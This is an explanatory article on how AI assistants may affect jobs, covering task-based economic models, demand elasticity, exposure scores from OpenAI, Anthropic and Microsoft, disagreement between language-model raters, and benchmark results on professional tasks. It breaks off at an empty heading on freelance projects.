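# AI assistants and jobs: which work is exposed to automation, what workers fear, and how employers can introduce AI with less harm to staff

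## What does it mean for an AI assistant to automate a job?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose AI system that one person directs in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. People use them at work to draft letters, summarise documents, write software and answer customers, tasks that take up much of the day in many offices. About half of US employees now use AI at work at least occasionally. Economists, employers and unions disagree about how this will affect employment, partly because "automate" can mean taking over some of a person's work or taking over the whole job.

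An assistant can work as a chat or as an agent. In a chat, the person asks, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. An accountant might paste in a client's email, ask for a reply, correct the figures and send it. An agent is the same kind of system with tools such as a browser or the firm's accounting software, and it carries out several steps before returning to the person. If the accountant asks an agent to close the month's books, it can fetch the invoices, match them to payments, flag any that do not match and draft the report. A chat needs a person to act between steps, so that person's time limits how much work the assistant can take on. With an agent, the person may only have to set the goal and check the result.

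It also matters who brings the tool to work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a high school art teacher in California who uses a chatbot, first ChatGPT and later a Google product, to adjust the tone of notes to parents. Fortune (2026) described a Bank of America employee who uses Erica, the bank's internal chatbot, for administrative tasks. An employee with a private account chooses the tool and the task and can often keep the time saved, perhaps without the employer knowing. An employer that supplies the tool can connect it to customer records, log how staff use it and, in time, reorganise the work around it. Private use has its own risks, such as confidential data leaving the firm, but it does not by itself give a manager a plan for running the department with fewer people.

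### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually divide each occupation into tasks, the separate activities that make it up. For the United States, they mostly take these from O\*NET, a government database that lists the tasks of around 800 occupations. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) traces the approach to David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who sorted tasks into routine and non-routine, cognitive and manual. They argued that automation replaces people in routine tasks and makes them more productive in the rest. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later built a model of the whole economy on the same idea, in which firms assign each task to a machine or a person. Employment in the model depends on whether innovation creates new tasks for people faster than machines take over the old ones.

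Researchers divide jobs into tasks because technology seldom replaces a whole occupation at once, as the economist Joshua Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. In teaching, for example, AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, according to Anthropic's study of how its own assistant is used.

Automation is the use of AI to do a task in place of a person. In augmentation, a person still does the task with the AI's help. If an insurance clerk asks an assistant for a draft letter and rewrites it, the assistant has augmented letter-writing. If the letters go out without anyone reading them first, it has automated the task. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or that people already use it for. Displacement is a person's loss of a job, or of the chance to be hired for it, because the work is done another way.

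An exposure score measures where the technology applies. A clerk who does every task twice as fast with an assistant is fully exposed but may keep the job. People often confuse exposure with displacement. Imas observes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that readers who hear that a job is 80 percent exposed tend to picture 80 percent of it disappearing.

Radiology is the standard example. Ten years ago the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better than they did. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* revisits that forecast. More than 500 AI imaging products now have clearance from the US regulator, and radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, they check findings against a patient's history, decide what is urgent, explain results and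 sign the report. The case is weaker evidence than its popularity suggests, because an ageing population has increased demand for scans regardless of the software. But it does show that a forecaster can be largely right about how well software will do a task and still be wrong that it will replace the people who do the job.

### Why faster work need not mean fewer workers

Suppose a translation agency spends 40 percent of its working hours on first drafts, and an AI assistant halves the drafting time. The agency then needs 20 percent fewer hours to produce the same number of documents. But it can also charge less, which may bring in customers who used to go without translation.

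How many more depends on the demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Call it ε. Labour per document falls to 0.8 of its old level. If the price falls to 0.8 of its old level too, and the elasticity is the same at every price, the quantity sold changes by a factor of 0.8^(−ε). The labour needed is the product of the two:

labour needed = 0.8 × 0.8^(−ε)

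| Demand elasticity | Quantity sold (before = 1) | Labour needed (before = 1) | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | −20% |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 | −11% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 | none |
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.12 | +12% |

The same assistant, saving the same amount of time, removes about one job in nine if the elasticity is 0.5 and adds about one in eight if it is 1.5. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the number of jobs stays the same because the extra orders use up the hours that the assistant saved.

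The calculation assumes that the whole saving is passed on to customers, which often will not happen. Wages are only part of most firms' costs, the software costs money, and a firm with few competitors can keep the difference as profit. If only half the saving reaches the customer, the price falls by 10 percent while labour per document still falls by 20 percent. Employment then drops by about 11 percent at an elasticity of 1 and by about 6 percent even at 1.5. The elasticity would have to exceed 2.1 before the agency hired anyone. Job growth therefore depends both on customers responding strongly to price and on enough competition to bring the price down.

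It also matters whether one measures demand for one agency's translations or for translation as a whole. An agency that adopts the assistant first can undercut its rivals and take their business, so its own staff may see only growth. Once every agency has the assistant, the number of translators depends on how much more translation the public wants in total, and total demand usually responds less to lower prices than demand for a single agency does.

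Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a version of the hopeful argument in May 2026, suggesting that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will fill their days with the remaining 10 percent. Gans replies that this is one possible outcome. Lawyers who no longer have to review documents might give each client more attention and attract more clients by charging less. There might also be less legal work to do, and fewer lawyers needed to do it.

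### When a job's tasks depend on one another

The arithmetic so far treats an hour saved on drafting as an hour of labour the firm no longer needs. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) instead models jobs in which the value of the output is the product of the qualities of the tasks rather than their sum, so one bad task spoils the whole. A legal brief with excellent research, for example, is worth nothing if it misses the deadline. The name comes from a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, which refers to the faulty rubber seal, an O-ring, that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

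In Imas's model, a worker has *h* hours to divide among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it multiplied by a constant *a*. Spreading the time evenly gives each task a quality of *ah/n* and the job an output of (*ah/n*)^*n*. If the firm automates *k* of the tasks with a machine of fixed quality θ, the worker can spread the same hours evenly among the remaining *n*−*k* tasks, and output becomes θ^*k* × (*ah*/(*n*−*k*))^(*n*−*k*).

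If a worker splits a 40-hour week equally among four tasks and a machine takes over one, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three. If the machine does its task as well as the worker did, output rises by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4. Output still rises if the machine does the task worse, as long as its quality is above (3/4)³, or about 42 percent, of the worker's. Below that level, the machine's poor work outweighs the gains on the other three tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. When output rises in this way, automating one task makes the worker more valuable in the rest of the job, and their pay can rise as a result.

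The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. A lawyer who spends a third longer preparing for a negotiation will seldom get a result a third better. If returns diminish, the gain is smaller, but it remains as long as the extra time improves the work at all.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that scores that add up the exposed tasks will overstate displacement wherever tasks depend on one another. Anthropic reads their result to mean that employment effects in such jobs might appear only when AI has reached every task to some degree. Imas explains the employer's incentive with an example in which automating one task costs 10 million dollars. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm pays for the machine and still pays the worker. If it is the last task left, the same 10 million dollars removes the entire wage bill. The incentive to automate is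 therefore strongest for the last task, and one reader commented under Imas's essay that people in such jobs would become more and more valuable until, suddenly, they were not. If this is right, steady employment in a heavily exposed occupation is poor evidence about what will happen once AI can do the last few tasks.

The argument also implies that the jobs at greatest risk are not necessarily the ones with the highest exposure scores. A management consultant does research, analysis, slides, client meetings and several other tasks that support one another, and AI can already help with many of them. Imas considers a long-haul truck driver, who mostly drives, more vulnerable than the consultant, although the consultant scores far higher on the usual measures of exposure to language-based AI.

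Many jobs consist of largely independent tasks, so the O-ring picture does not fit them. In a call centre, one customer's refund does not depend on how well somebody handled another customer's address change. The translation arithmetic therefore applies unchanged, and if an assistant settles half the calls, the centre needs roughly half the staff for the same volume. Other jobs fall in between. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of the field, describes work by Demirer and colleagues that treats production as a sequence of steps, where the risk to a job depends on which tasks are next to each other. An assistant that can do three consecutive steps can take them as a block, but if the same steps are scattered through the day, a person has to hand work over and check it each time.

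Employers can also redraw jobs. The O-ring calculation assumes that the job stays the same and the worker spends the freed hours on better work. A manager with ten employees whose jobs are half automated could instead combine the remaining work into five or six full jobs, long before AI can do every task. Gans gives the example of a hospital that starts using software to read images. The hospital may create a broad role that combines patient consultation with supervision of the software, or split these duties between a senior clinician and a technical specialist. Studies that assume the old job descriptions will miss much of what happens to workers.

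Wages and employment can move in opposite directions. Gans illustrates this with an accounting clerk, an example from work by Autor and Neil Thompson. If software takes over the routine bookkeeping, clerks are left with the exceptions and client problems. Fewer people can do that work, so pay may rise while the number of clerks falls. If the software takes over the hardest part instead, more people qualify for the job, and employment may grow while wages fall.

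### How many workers and firms use AI

In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running survey of American employees, 53 percent said in the third quarter of 2026 that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent a few times a week or more, and 16 percent daily. Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* put occasional use at 40 percent and daily use at 8 percent in 2025, so daily use doubled in a little over a year. Daily use is still concentrated in a few industries. In technology, 44 percent of employees use AI every day, as do 29 percent in finance and 24 percent in professional services, compared with 8 to 17 percent in other industries.

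AI's share of work looks much smaller when measured in hours. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reported the May results of the GenAI Adoption Tracker, which draws on a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64. It found that 45.2 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but that this use accounted for only 6.3 percent of all working hours and saved an estimated 2.2 percent of all working hours. For an industry with that average saving and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula above would give a fall in employment of about 1 percent.

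The share is lower among firms. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a large rotating sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, gives the latest figure as 25.0 percent, with 28.2 percent expecting to use it within six months. The share is above 60 percent in computing and publishing. It also rises with firm size. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) averaged six successive surveys up to early October and found that the share was 40.7 percent among firms with 250 or more employees, compared with 21.1 percent among those with five to nine.

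Census figures from different dates are hard to compare because the Bureau has changed its question. Until November 2025 the question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services", and it now covers any business function. Among the largest firms, the share answering yes rose from about 12 percent in September 2025 to about 30 percent in February 2026, and much of that rise must come from the new wording. On 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau changed the question again to ask about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. Nobody yet knows whether the new name affects the answers.

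Surveys of workers and of firms also count different things. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that about 18 percent of firms used AI at the end of 2025, while about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work. Much of the gap arises because the Census counts a shop with four staff the same as a company with forty thousand. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that weighting firms by employment raised the 18 percent to 32 percent. Some of the rest is probably people like the art teacher, who use an assistant their employer didn't buy. A survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia found that a much higher share of firms, 69 percent, used AI (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*). More than two thirds of those executives used AI regularly themselves,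 for an average of an hour and a half a week.

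## Which jobs are most exposed, and how is exposure measured?

Researchers measure a job's exposure to AI by scoring every task that O\*NET lists for it and averaging the scores. This lets them compare occupations, such as paralegal and payroll clerk, which they can't do with a survey that only counts the people who use AI at work. Some researchers base the scores on their judgment of what an AI assistant could do, and others on counts of what people already ask one to do. The two methods can give very different numbers for the same job. Results within each method also vary with who judges the tasks or which company supplies the data.

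### Scoring what an assistant could do

Most current work builds on *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, led by a team at OpenAI. For each task, they asked whether a worker using a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone would save that much time, 0.5 if the saving would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 graded 19,265 tasks, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), a comparison of seven such measures. A job's exposure, which Eloundou and her co-authors label β, is the average score of its tasks.

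The half point is a compromise between the 2023 paper's lower figure, α, which leaves out every task that needs extra software, and its higher one, γ, which counts those tasks in full. The gap between them matters more now because agents can open a firm's records and fill in web forms, which chatbots could not do in early 2023. Some tasks that scored 0.5 then would probably score 1 today.

By this measure, according to a summary by the AI company Cohere (2026), 80 percent of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent have at least half. *AI Exposure Scores* cautions that these figures describe what was technically feasible in early 2023, for American job descriptions and tasks whose output someone can check.

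An older method starts from human abilities instead of tasks. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans asked 2,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, whether particular AI applications could be used for each of 52 abilities that O\*NET lists. They turned the answers into scores for 774 occupations, with the average set to 0. The scores can rank jobs but not show what share of a job's work AI could help with.

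All of these measures use American descriptions of work. A bookkeeper in Lagos may do different tasks from one in Chicago, with different software. For the rest of the world, the usual source is an index that the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, refined in 2025. It places about one in four workers worldwide in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, and about one in three in high-income countries, where more people work in offices. According to *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), the index extends Eloundou's approach and likewise relies on a language model's answers to a prompt. Any errors in those answers therefore affect its rankings too. OpenAI's *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity* extends the company's own framework, described below, to the European Union.

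### Counting what people use assistants for

Microsoft researchers led by Kiran Tomlinson instead looked at how people use AI. For *Working with AI* (2025), they sorted Copilot conversations into the work activities that O\*NET lists, once by what the user wanted to get done and once by what the assistant did. If a shopkeeper asks how to fix a till, the user's activity is repairing equipment and the assistant's is explaining how. The sample held 200,000 anonymised US conversations from nine months of 2024, according to *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026).

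The Microsoft team gave each occupation an "AI applicability score". The score is higher when more of the job's activities appear often in Copilot conversations, when Copilot completed those activities more often, and when it could handle more of each one. Telemarketers score 0.40, proofreaders 0.38, dishwashers 0.02 and roofers 0.01. A score of 0.40 does not mean that Copilot can do 40 percent of a telemarketer's work.

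Anthropic combined the two methods in March 2026 in a measure it calls observed exposure. A task counts only if it scores above zero on Eloundou's scale and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude, either in chats or in software that firms have built on the model. Anthropic gives the task full weight if people have automated it and half weight if they use Claude to augment their own work. It then averages across tasks according to the share of working time each one takes. The conversations date from August and November 2025.

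Almost everything people do with Claude is something Eloundou's raters thought possible. Tasks they scored 0 make up 3 percent of the use, and tasks they scored 1 make up 68 percent. But people don't use Claude for everything the raters thought possible. For example, the raters gave a 1 to authorising drug refills and sending prescription details to pharmacies, and Anthropic has never seen Claude do it. An assistant could surely speed up the paperwork, but laws, pharmacy software and the need for someone to check each prescription may all be obstacles.

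### One job scored both ways

Take an invented job, a claims assistant at a small insurer, with four tasks.

| Task | Share of time | Theoretical score | Contribution | Use seen | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering routine emails | 40% | 1 | 0.40 | automated | 1 | 0.40 |
| Checking claims against policy records | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | augmented | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Inspecting damaged goods | 20% | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
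| Writing a weekly summary | 10% | 1 | 0.10 | none | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **0.65** | | | **0.55** |

Theoretical exposure is 0.65 and observed exposure is 0.55. The whole difference comes from the weekly summary, which an AI assistant could write but nobody has asked one to write.

The claims checks add 0.15 to both totals, but for different reasons. They get half weight in the theoretical column because the assistant needs extra software to be of much use, and half weight in the observed column because a person still does the checking. If the insurer connected an assistant to its records and fully automated the checks, observed exposure would rise to 0.70, above the theoretical figure. Observed exposure is therefore not strictly a part of theoretical exposure, although Anthropic presents it as a part that grows over time.

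The time shares also affect the scores. If each of the four tasks took 25 percent of the time, theoretical exposure would fall only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.63, while observed exposure would fall from 0.55 to 0.38. Good data on how people divide their working time are scarce. According to Mouchel and colleagues, Eloundou's team treated all of a job's core tasks as equally important, and Anthropic had a language model estimate the hours. Mouchel and colleagues use workers' answers to O\*NET surveys.

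### Which jobs rank highest, and who holds them

Computer programmers top Anthropic's list, with 75 percent of their work covered. Customer service representatives come second, largely because firms are building Claude into their support systems. Data entry clerks are at 67 percent, and financial analysts are also near the top. Thirty percent of workers have no coverage, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards and bartenders. Microsoft's ranking is similar, with writing, editing, programming, sales and customer service at the top and manual work at the bottom.

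The gap between theoretical exposure and actual use is wide even where use is heaviest. Across computer and mathematical occupations, 94 percent of the work is exposed to language models by Eloundou's scores, while actual use of Claude covers 33 percent. The theoretical figure for office and administrative work is 90 percent.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), published in August, sorts occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure relative to one another. TechInformed reports that the Bureau combined five existing measures, three theoretical and two based on use of Claude and Copilot, and placed 206 occupations in the top group. That group includes both web developers and customer service representatives, but the Bureau expects the number of web developers to grow by nearly 4 percent by 2035 and the number of customer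 service representatives to fall by 5 percent, or 141,800 jobs. It warns that its categories do not separate automation from augmentation and are not forecasts.

The contrast is sharper between whole groups of occupations. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), office and administrative jobs will shrink by 4.0 percent between 2025 and 2035, while computer and mathematical jobs will grow by 7.3 percent, about twice the rate for all jobs. Yet Eloundou's scores for the two groups are similar, at 90 and 94 percent. The Bureau expects demand for AI systems to create work for people who build them, but it is unlikely to create comparable work for typists.

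Anthropic did find a link between its own measure and an earlier round of these projections. For every 10 points of observed exposure, projected growth over the decade to 2034 was 0.6 percentage points lower, so an occupation with 75 percent exposure would grow 4.5 points less than one with none. Eloundou's score showed no such link. Anthropic treats the link as modest support from an independent source, though the source is not quite independent because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had used Felten's scores and then Eloundou's to pick out occupations that generative AI might affect. But if that overlap explained the link, Eloundou's score should have shown it too.

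Workers in exposed jobs are, on average, better paid and more educated than those in unexposed ones. Anthropic compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who have no exposure, using official survey data from just before the release of ChatGPT. The exposed group earned 47 percent more, and its share of women was 16 percentage points higher. Of the exposed workers, 17.4 percent had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed workers. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, also found that women were more exposed than men and that exposure was highest in well-paid jobs that require more education. They found White and especially Asian workers more exposed than other groups.

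The exposed group's average wage is 47 percent higher partly because the group includes programmers and financial analysts. It also includes data entry clerks and call centre staff, who earn far less and have fewer savings to live on while they look for other work.

### OpenAI's four groups

Exposure scores leave out customer demand and the law. A fully exposed job may still be safe because the law requires a person to sign, or because lower prices bring in more orders. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, published by OpenAI, tried to account for both factors and sorted 921 US occupations using three questions in turn.

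The first question is whether AI can do a meaningful share of the work. If it can't, Richmond expects less change in the short term, and 46 percent of jobs are in this group. If it can, the next question is whether lower prices would raise demand enough to keep everyone busy. The 12 percent of jobs where they would may grow. For the rest, Richmond asked whether the work still needs a person. The 24 percent that do will "reorganize", meaning the occupation survives with different tasks and perhaps fewer people. The remaining 18 percent are at higher risk of automation because AI can do much of the work, demand will not grow enough to make up for it, and nothing requires a human.

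A person can be necessary for three reasons in this scheme: a licence or legal responsibility, a relationship such as teaching or care, or physical presence. Court reporters, for example, have some of the highest exposure scores of any occupation, but in most jurisdictions a human must certify each transcript. Richmond chose a strict definition that ignores customers' preferences. Customer service representatives therefore count as replaceable even though many callers would rather speak to a person, so the 18 percent may be too high.

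Two of the three inputs are a language model's estimates. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged which occupations need a human. A GPT-5.4 model also read each occupation's O\*NET profile to estimate demand elasticity, or how much more of the occupation's output people would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10 percent. Its estimates were among the highest for software developers and graphic designers and among the lowest for firefighters. Richmond considers the results largely consistent with published research, but the elasticities for teachers range from 0.3 to 0.45, while the one study cited for comparison, from Wisconsin, found 0.72. Whether a job is placed in the growing or the shrinking groups depends on its demand elasticity, which Richmond says is the input least supported by direct observation.

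Richmond then checked the groups against work-related use of ChatGPT in the second half of 2025 and reports that people used it about three times as much in the high-risk jobs as in those facing less immediate change.

| Group | Share of jobs | Task time AI could affect | Task time with ChatGPT use | Use as a share of what is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% |
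| Will reorganize | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% |
| May grow | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% |

The last column, calculated from Richmond's figures, weakens the check. High-risk jobs see more ChatGPT use mostly because they contain more work that ChatGPT can do. Relative to the amount of such work, use hardly differs between the groups, and it is highest in the jobs that Richmond expects to grow. The usage data therefore support the exposure measure but provide little evidence that the new parts of the framework, human necessity and elasticity, sort jobs correctly.

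The groups are most useful as a list of things to find out about a job besides its exposure. Richmond does not present them as forecasts of job loss and concedes that they ignore how tasks within a job depend on one another, the problem that Gans and Goldfarb raised.

### When different chatbots rate the same jobs

In May 2026 several news outlets reported that chatbots gave different answers about which jobs AI threatens. According to Business Today's *Which jobs are most exposed to AI?* (2026), Claude rated accountants as highly vulnerable and Gemini rated them much lower, and the ratings differed most for managers and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. The reports were based on *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* by Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), who gave Eloundou's scoring instructions and the same O\*NET tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, changing only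 the model.

Exposure estimates depend on which AI model rates the tasks. Average exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent of a job's tasks, and pairs of models gave the same label to between 57 and 73 percent of tasks. The share of occupations at high risk was 3 percent by one model's ratings and 51 percent by another's, Yin said in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. The original GPT-4 rating put economists' exposure at 10 percent, while GPT-5 put it at just over 50 percent and Claude at 80 percent, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*.

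The disagreement also affects research on employment. Economists often test whether jobs with high scores have lost workers compared with jobs with low scores. When Yin and colleagues ran such a test on US counties, they found a statistically significant fall in employment using one model's scores, but a small rise that could have been chance using another's with the same employment data. They recommend that any study using scores from a language model report results from several models. They also object that the method is circular, because it uses the technology under study to measure its own reach.

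Models agreed more closely in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which scores tasks by whether an AI system could learn them through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and feedback. With those instructions, three newer models from different companies produced almost the same ordering of 888 occupations. The correlations with the main model's scores were 0.971 and 0.965, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and average exposure ranged only from 29 to 33 percent. All three put computer work at the top, office work next and construction at the bottom. Eloundou's instructions may require more guesswork, because a rater has to judge whether a model plus some unspecified software could halve the time for a task.

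*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) falls between these results. Eight models that rated tasks in government jobs agreed only moderately, and they disagreed most about administrative and clerical duties, the work people worry about. Older versions of the models rated tasks about 0.1 lower on average and ranked jobs differently. Updating a model can change the ranking more than switching to another company's model. The correlation between the older and newer version was 0.54 for Meta's Llama and 0.36 for Amazon's Nova, compared with 0.68 between two current models from different companies.

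Small technical choices also affect the results. When Mouchel and colleagues changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, more than 20 percent of task labels changed. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of the work that people in different countries could hand to agents, uses two Claude models as raters. The main one was very consistent when asked the same question twice. But its average rating rose from 1.33 to 1.64 when the researchers left in the standard instructions telling it that it was a coding agent with tools.

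The broad ranking of occupations by exposure seems fairly reliable. On nearly every recent measure, computer and office work have high exposure, while construction and kitchen work have low exposure. An exact percentage for one occupation, especially a managerial one, is much less reliable and is not a sound basis for choosing or leaving a career.

### Scoring from evidence

Two groups proposed in 2026 to replace a model's unaided opinion with something that others can inspect. Mouchel and colleagues collected more than 34,000 news articles from 2025 and early 2026 and 19,000 research abstracts. For each task, their system retrieves the most relevant of these and adds O\*NET's description of the workplace, such as how much of the job takes place face to face. A model then assigns a score. With this method, changing the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, altered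 fewer than 1.6 percent of labels. The system rated more tasks as unexposed than Eloundou's scores did, although the AI systems being assessed were three years newer.

Stable scores can still be wrong, so the team tested them in two ways. Five people reviewed 200 cases where the scores with and without evidence differed, and the majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70 percent of them. However, the five were authors and members of the research group, and they agreed with one another only moderately. The new scores also matched Anthropic's usage data slightly better. This is weak support for a measure of what AI could do, because people are slow to adopt even tools that work. News coverage is thin for many manual trades, so the model's scores for those jobs are still guesses.

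In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues at Stanford (2026) had a language model simulate a worker. The simulated worker broke each task into steps, then estimated how long each step takes and how much of that time a chatbot would save. The researchers ran this three times and took the middle result. By this method, current models could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks in 47 percent of occupations. Typical scoring instructions, with the same thresholds, gave 69 percent.

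The restaurant host's job shows why the estimates differ. For taking and recording reservations, the conventional method predicted a time saving of 80 to 100 percent. The simulation put the saving below 25 percent because it included updating the waiting list and phoning guests when a table comes free, which a chatbot without access to the booking system cannot do. Wan and colleagues found that, apart from the need for physical presence, the main obstacles were privacy rules and companies' internal systems. The simulation covers only chatbots, and an agent connected to the booking system could do both of the host's extra tasks, so the 47 percent is probably too low for the assistants that firms are now installing. A language model also estimated the minutes, so the circularity that Yin and colleagues object to remains, though it is easier to inspect. Measuring how well assistants perform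 actual work assignments requires tests on such work.

### Whose conversations the data count

Usage data don't rely on a model's estimate of what it can do, but each dataset covers only one company's customers. Programmers top Anthropic's ranking partly because they use Claude heavily. OpenAI's figures cover consumer accounts and exclude the versions of ChatGPT that companies buy for their staff, where much of the routine automation probably happens.

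In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) changed only the company whose conversation records supplied the exposure scores in an employment study. The estimated effect on employment since the release of ChatGPT changed by a factor of 1.9. Even the direction of the estimated effect differed between data from consumer customers and data from business customers of the same company.

The companies also do not know most users' occupations. OpenAI matches conversations to tasks, and tasks to the jobs that O\*NET lists them under. If a florist asks ChatGPT to repair a spreadsheet of the month's accounts, the conversation adds to the measured exposure of bookkeepers rather than florists. This method is defensible for finding out which tasks AI can take over, but it is a poor guide to which workers are using AI.

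Zeros in usage data need to be read with particular care. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic's January 2026 report gives usage for only 17 percent of O\*NET tasks, because it leaves out tasks that appear in too few conversations or accounts. They also estimated that 79 percent of the tasks on which a chatbot could save substantial time show little or no Claude use. Laws or customers' wishes will keep use low for some of those tasks. For others, a firm may only need to buy the software, and the job would go from unexposed to heavily exposed within a year or so without any advance in AI.

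### How earlier forecasts turned out

In the best-known forecast of this kind, published in 2017, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. They used a statistical model to calculate a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations, and counted anything above 70 percent as high risk. They expected jobs to be safer if they required creativity, social intelligence or handling objects in cluttered places. They rated low-paid routine jobs as the most vulnerable. Generative AI has since proved useful for writing and programming, which they had considered relatively safe.

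Broady and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared Frey and Osborne's forecast with actual changes in employment between 2019 and 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3 percent across 36 high-risk occupations, with telemarketers down 51 percent and switchboard operators down 47 percent. In moderate-risk occupations, the average fall was 6 percent. Employment in 19 low-risk occupations grew by an average of 1.9 percent, according to slides from the Chicago Fed. Low-risk occupations did better than the others, as forecast, but moderate-risk occupations did worse than high-risk ones.

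That last result depends on a single occupation: models, the people who display clothes, whose number rose by 131 percent. Each occupation counts equally in the average, however few people work in it. Without models, the high-risk average is a fall of about 6 percent, the same as in the moderate group. The test also covers only 70 occupations, all taken from the top and bottom of Microsoft's Copilot ranking, and the period includes the pandemic. It supports the claim that Frey and Osborne's scores contained some information about which jobs would shrink, but it does not support reading 47 percent as the share of jobs that would disappear. Five years is also a short time to test a forecast that looked a decade or two ahead.

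Offshoring is a closer parallel because it also threatened office workers. In the 2000s, the economist Alan Blinder estimated that employers could move roughly a quarter of US jobs abroad. Anthropic recounts that a decade later, most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate. Blinder had measured which jobs could move, but many readers took his figure as a prediction. Exposure scores are similar in that they measure which tasks AI could speed up.

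Official forecasts have a slightly better record. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has usually been right about which occupations would grow and which would shrink, but its projections have improved little on extending past trends in a straight line. The link Anthropic found between its own scores and those projections is therefore weaker support for the scores than it first appears.

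## How much of a job can an assistant do today?

Exposure scores don't show whether an assistant's work is good enough to use, so researchers test that directly. They give AI systems paid work and have people judge the results, or they give some workers an assistant and compare them with workers who don't have one. On single, well-described office tasks, professionals rate the best systems' work as at least equal to a colleague's in more than four out of five cases. On whole freelance projects, the best published rate is about one in six.

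### Office tasks judged blind

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a test covering 44 occupations that consist mostly of knowledge work, from lawyers and nurses to order clerks. For each occupation, experienced professionals wrote 30 tasks based on real work products, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The AI gets the instructions and reference files and must produce the finished document, spreadsheet or slides. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the AI's work with the task writer's own, without knowing which is which, and rate the AI's as better, as good or worse.

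The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under half. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3 percent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Because ties count, two equally good professionals would each score more than 50 percent against the other. Graders preferred the human's work to GPT-5.5's in only 15 percent of comparisons, which is a more telling figure.

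Newer results on the same tasks compare models only with one another. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and in late November 2026 it put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points. Meta's Muse Wonder Full and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro were within 10 points, well inside the margin of error. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the company's July model led GPT-5.5 by 254 points on an earlier version of this ranking. By the usual chess formula, judges would prefer the July model's work to GPT-5.5's about four times out of five. Today's best models would therefore probably score above 84.9 percent against professionals, though these ratings can't show by how much.

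### Whole freelance projects

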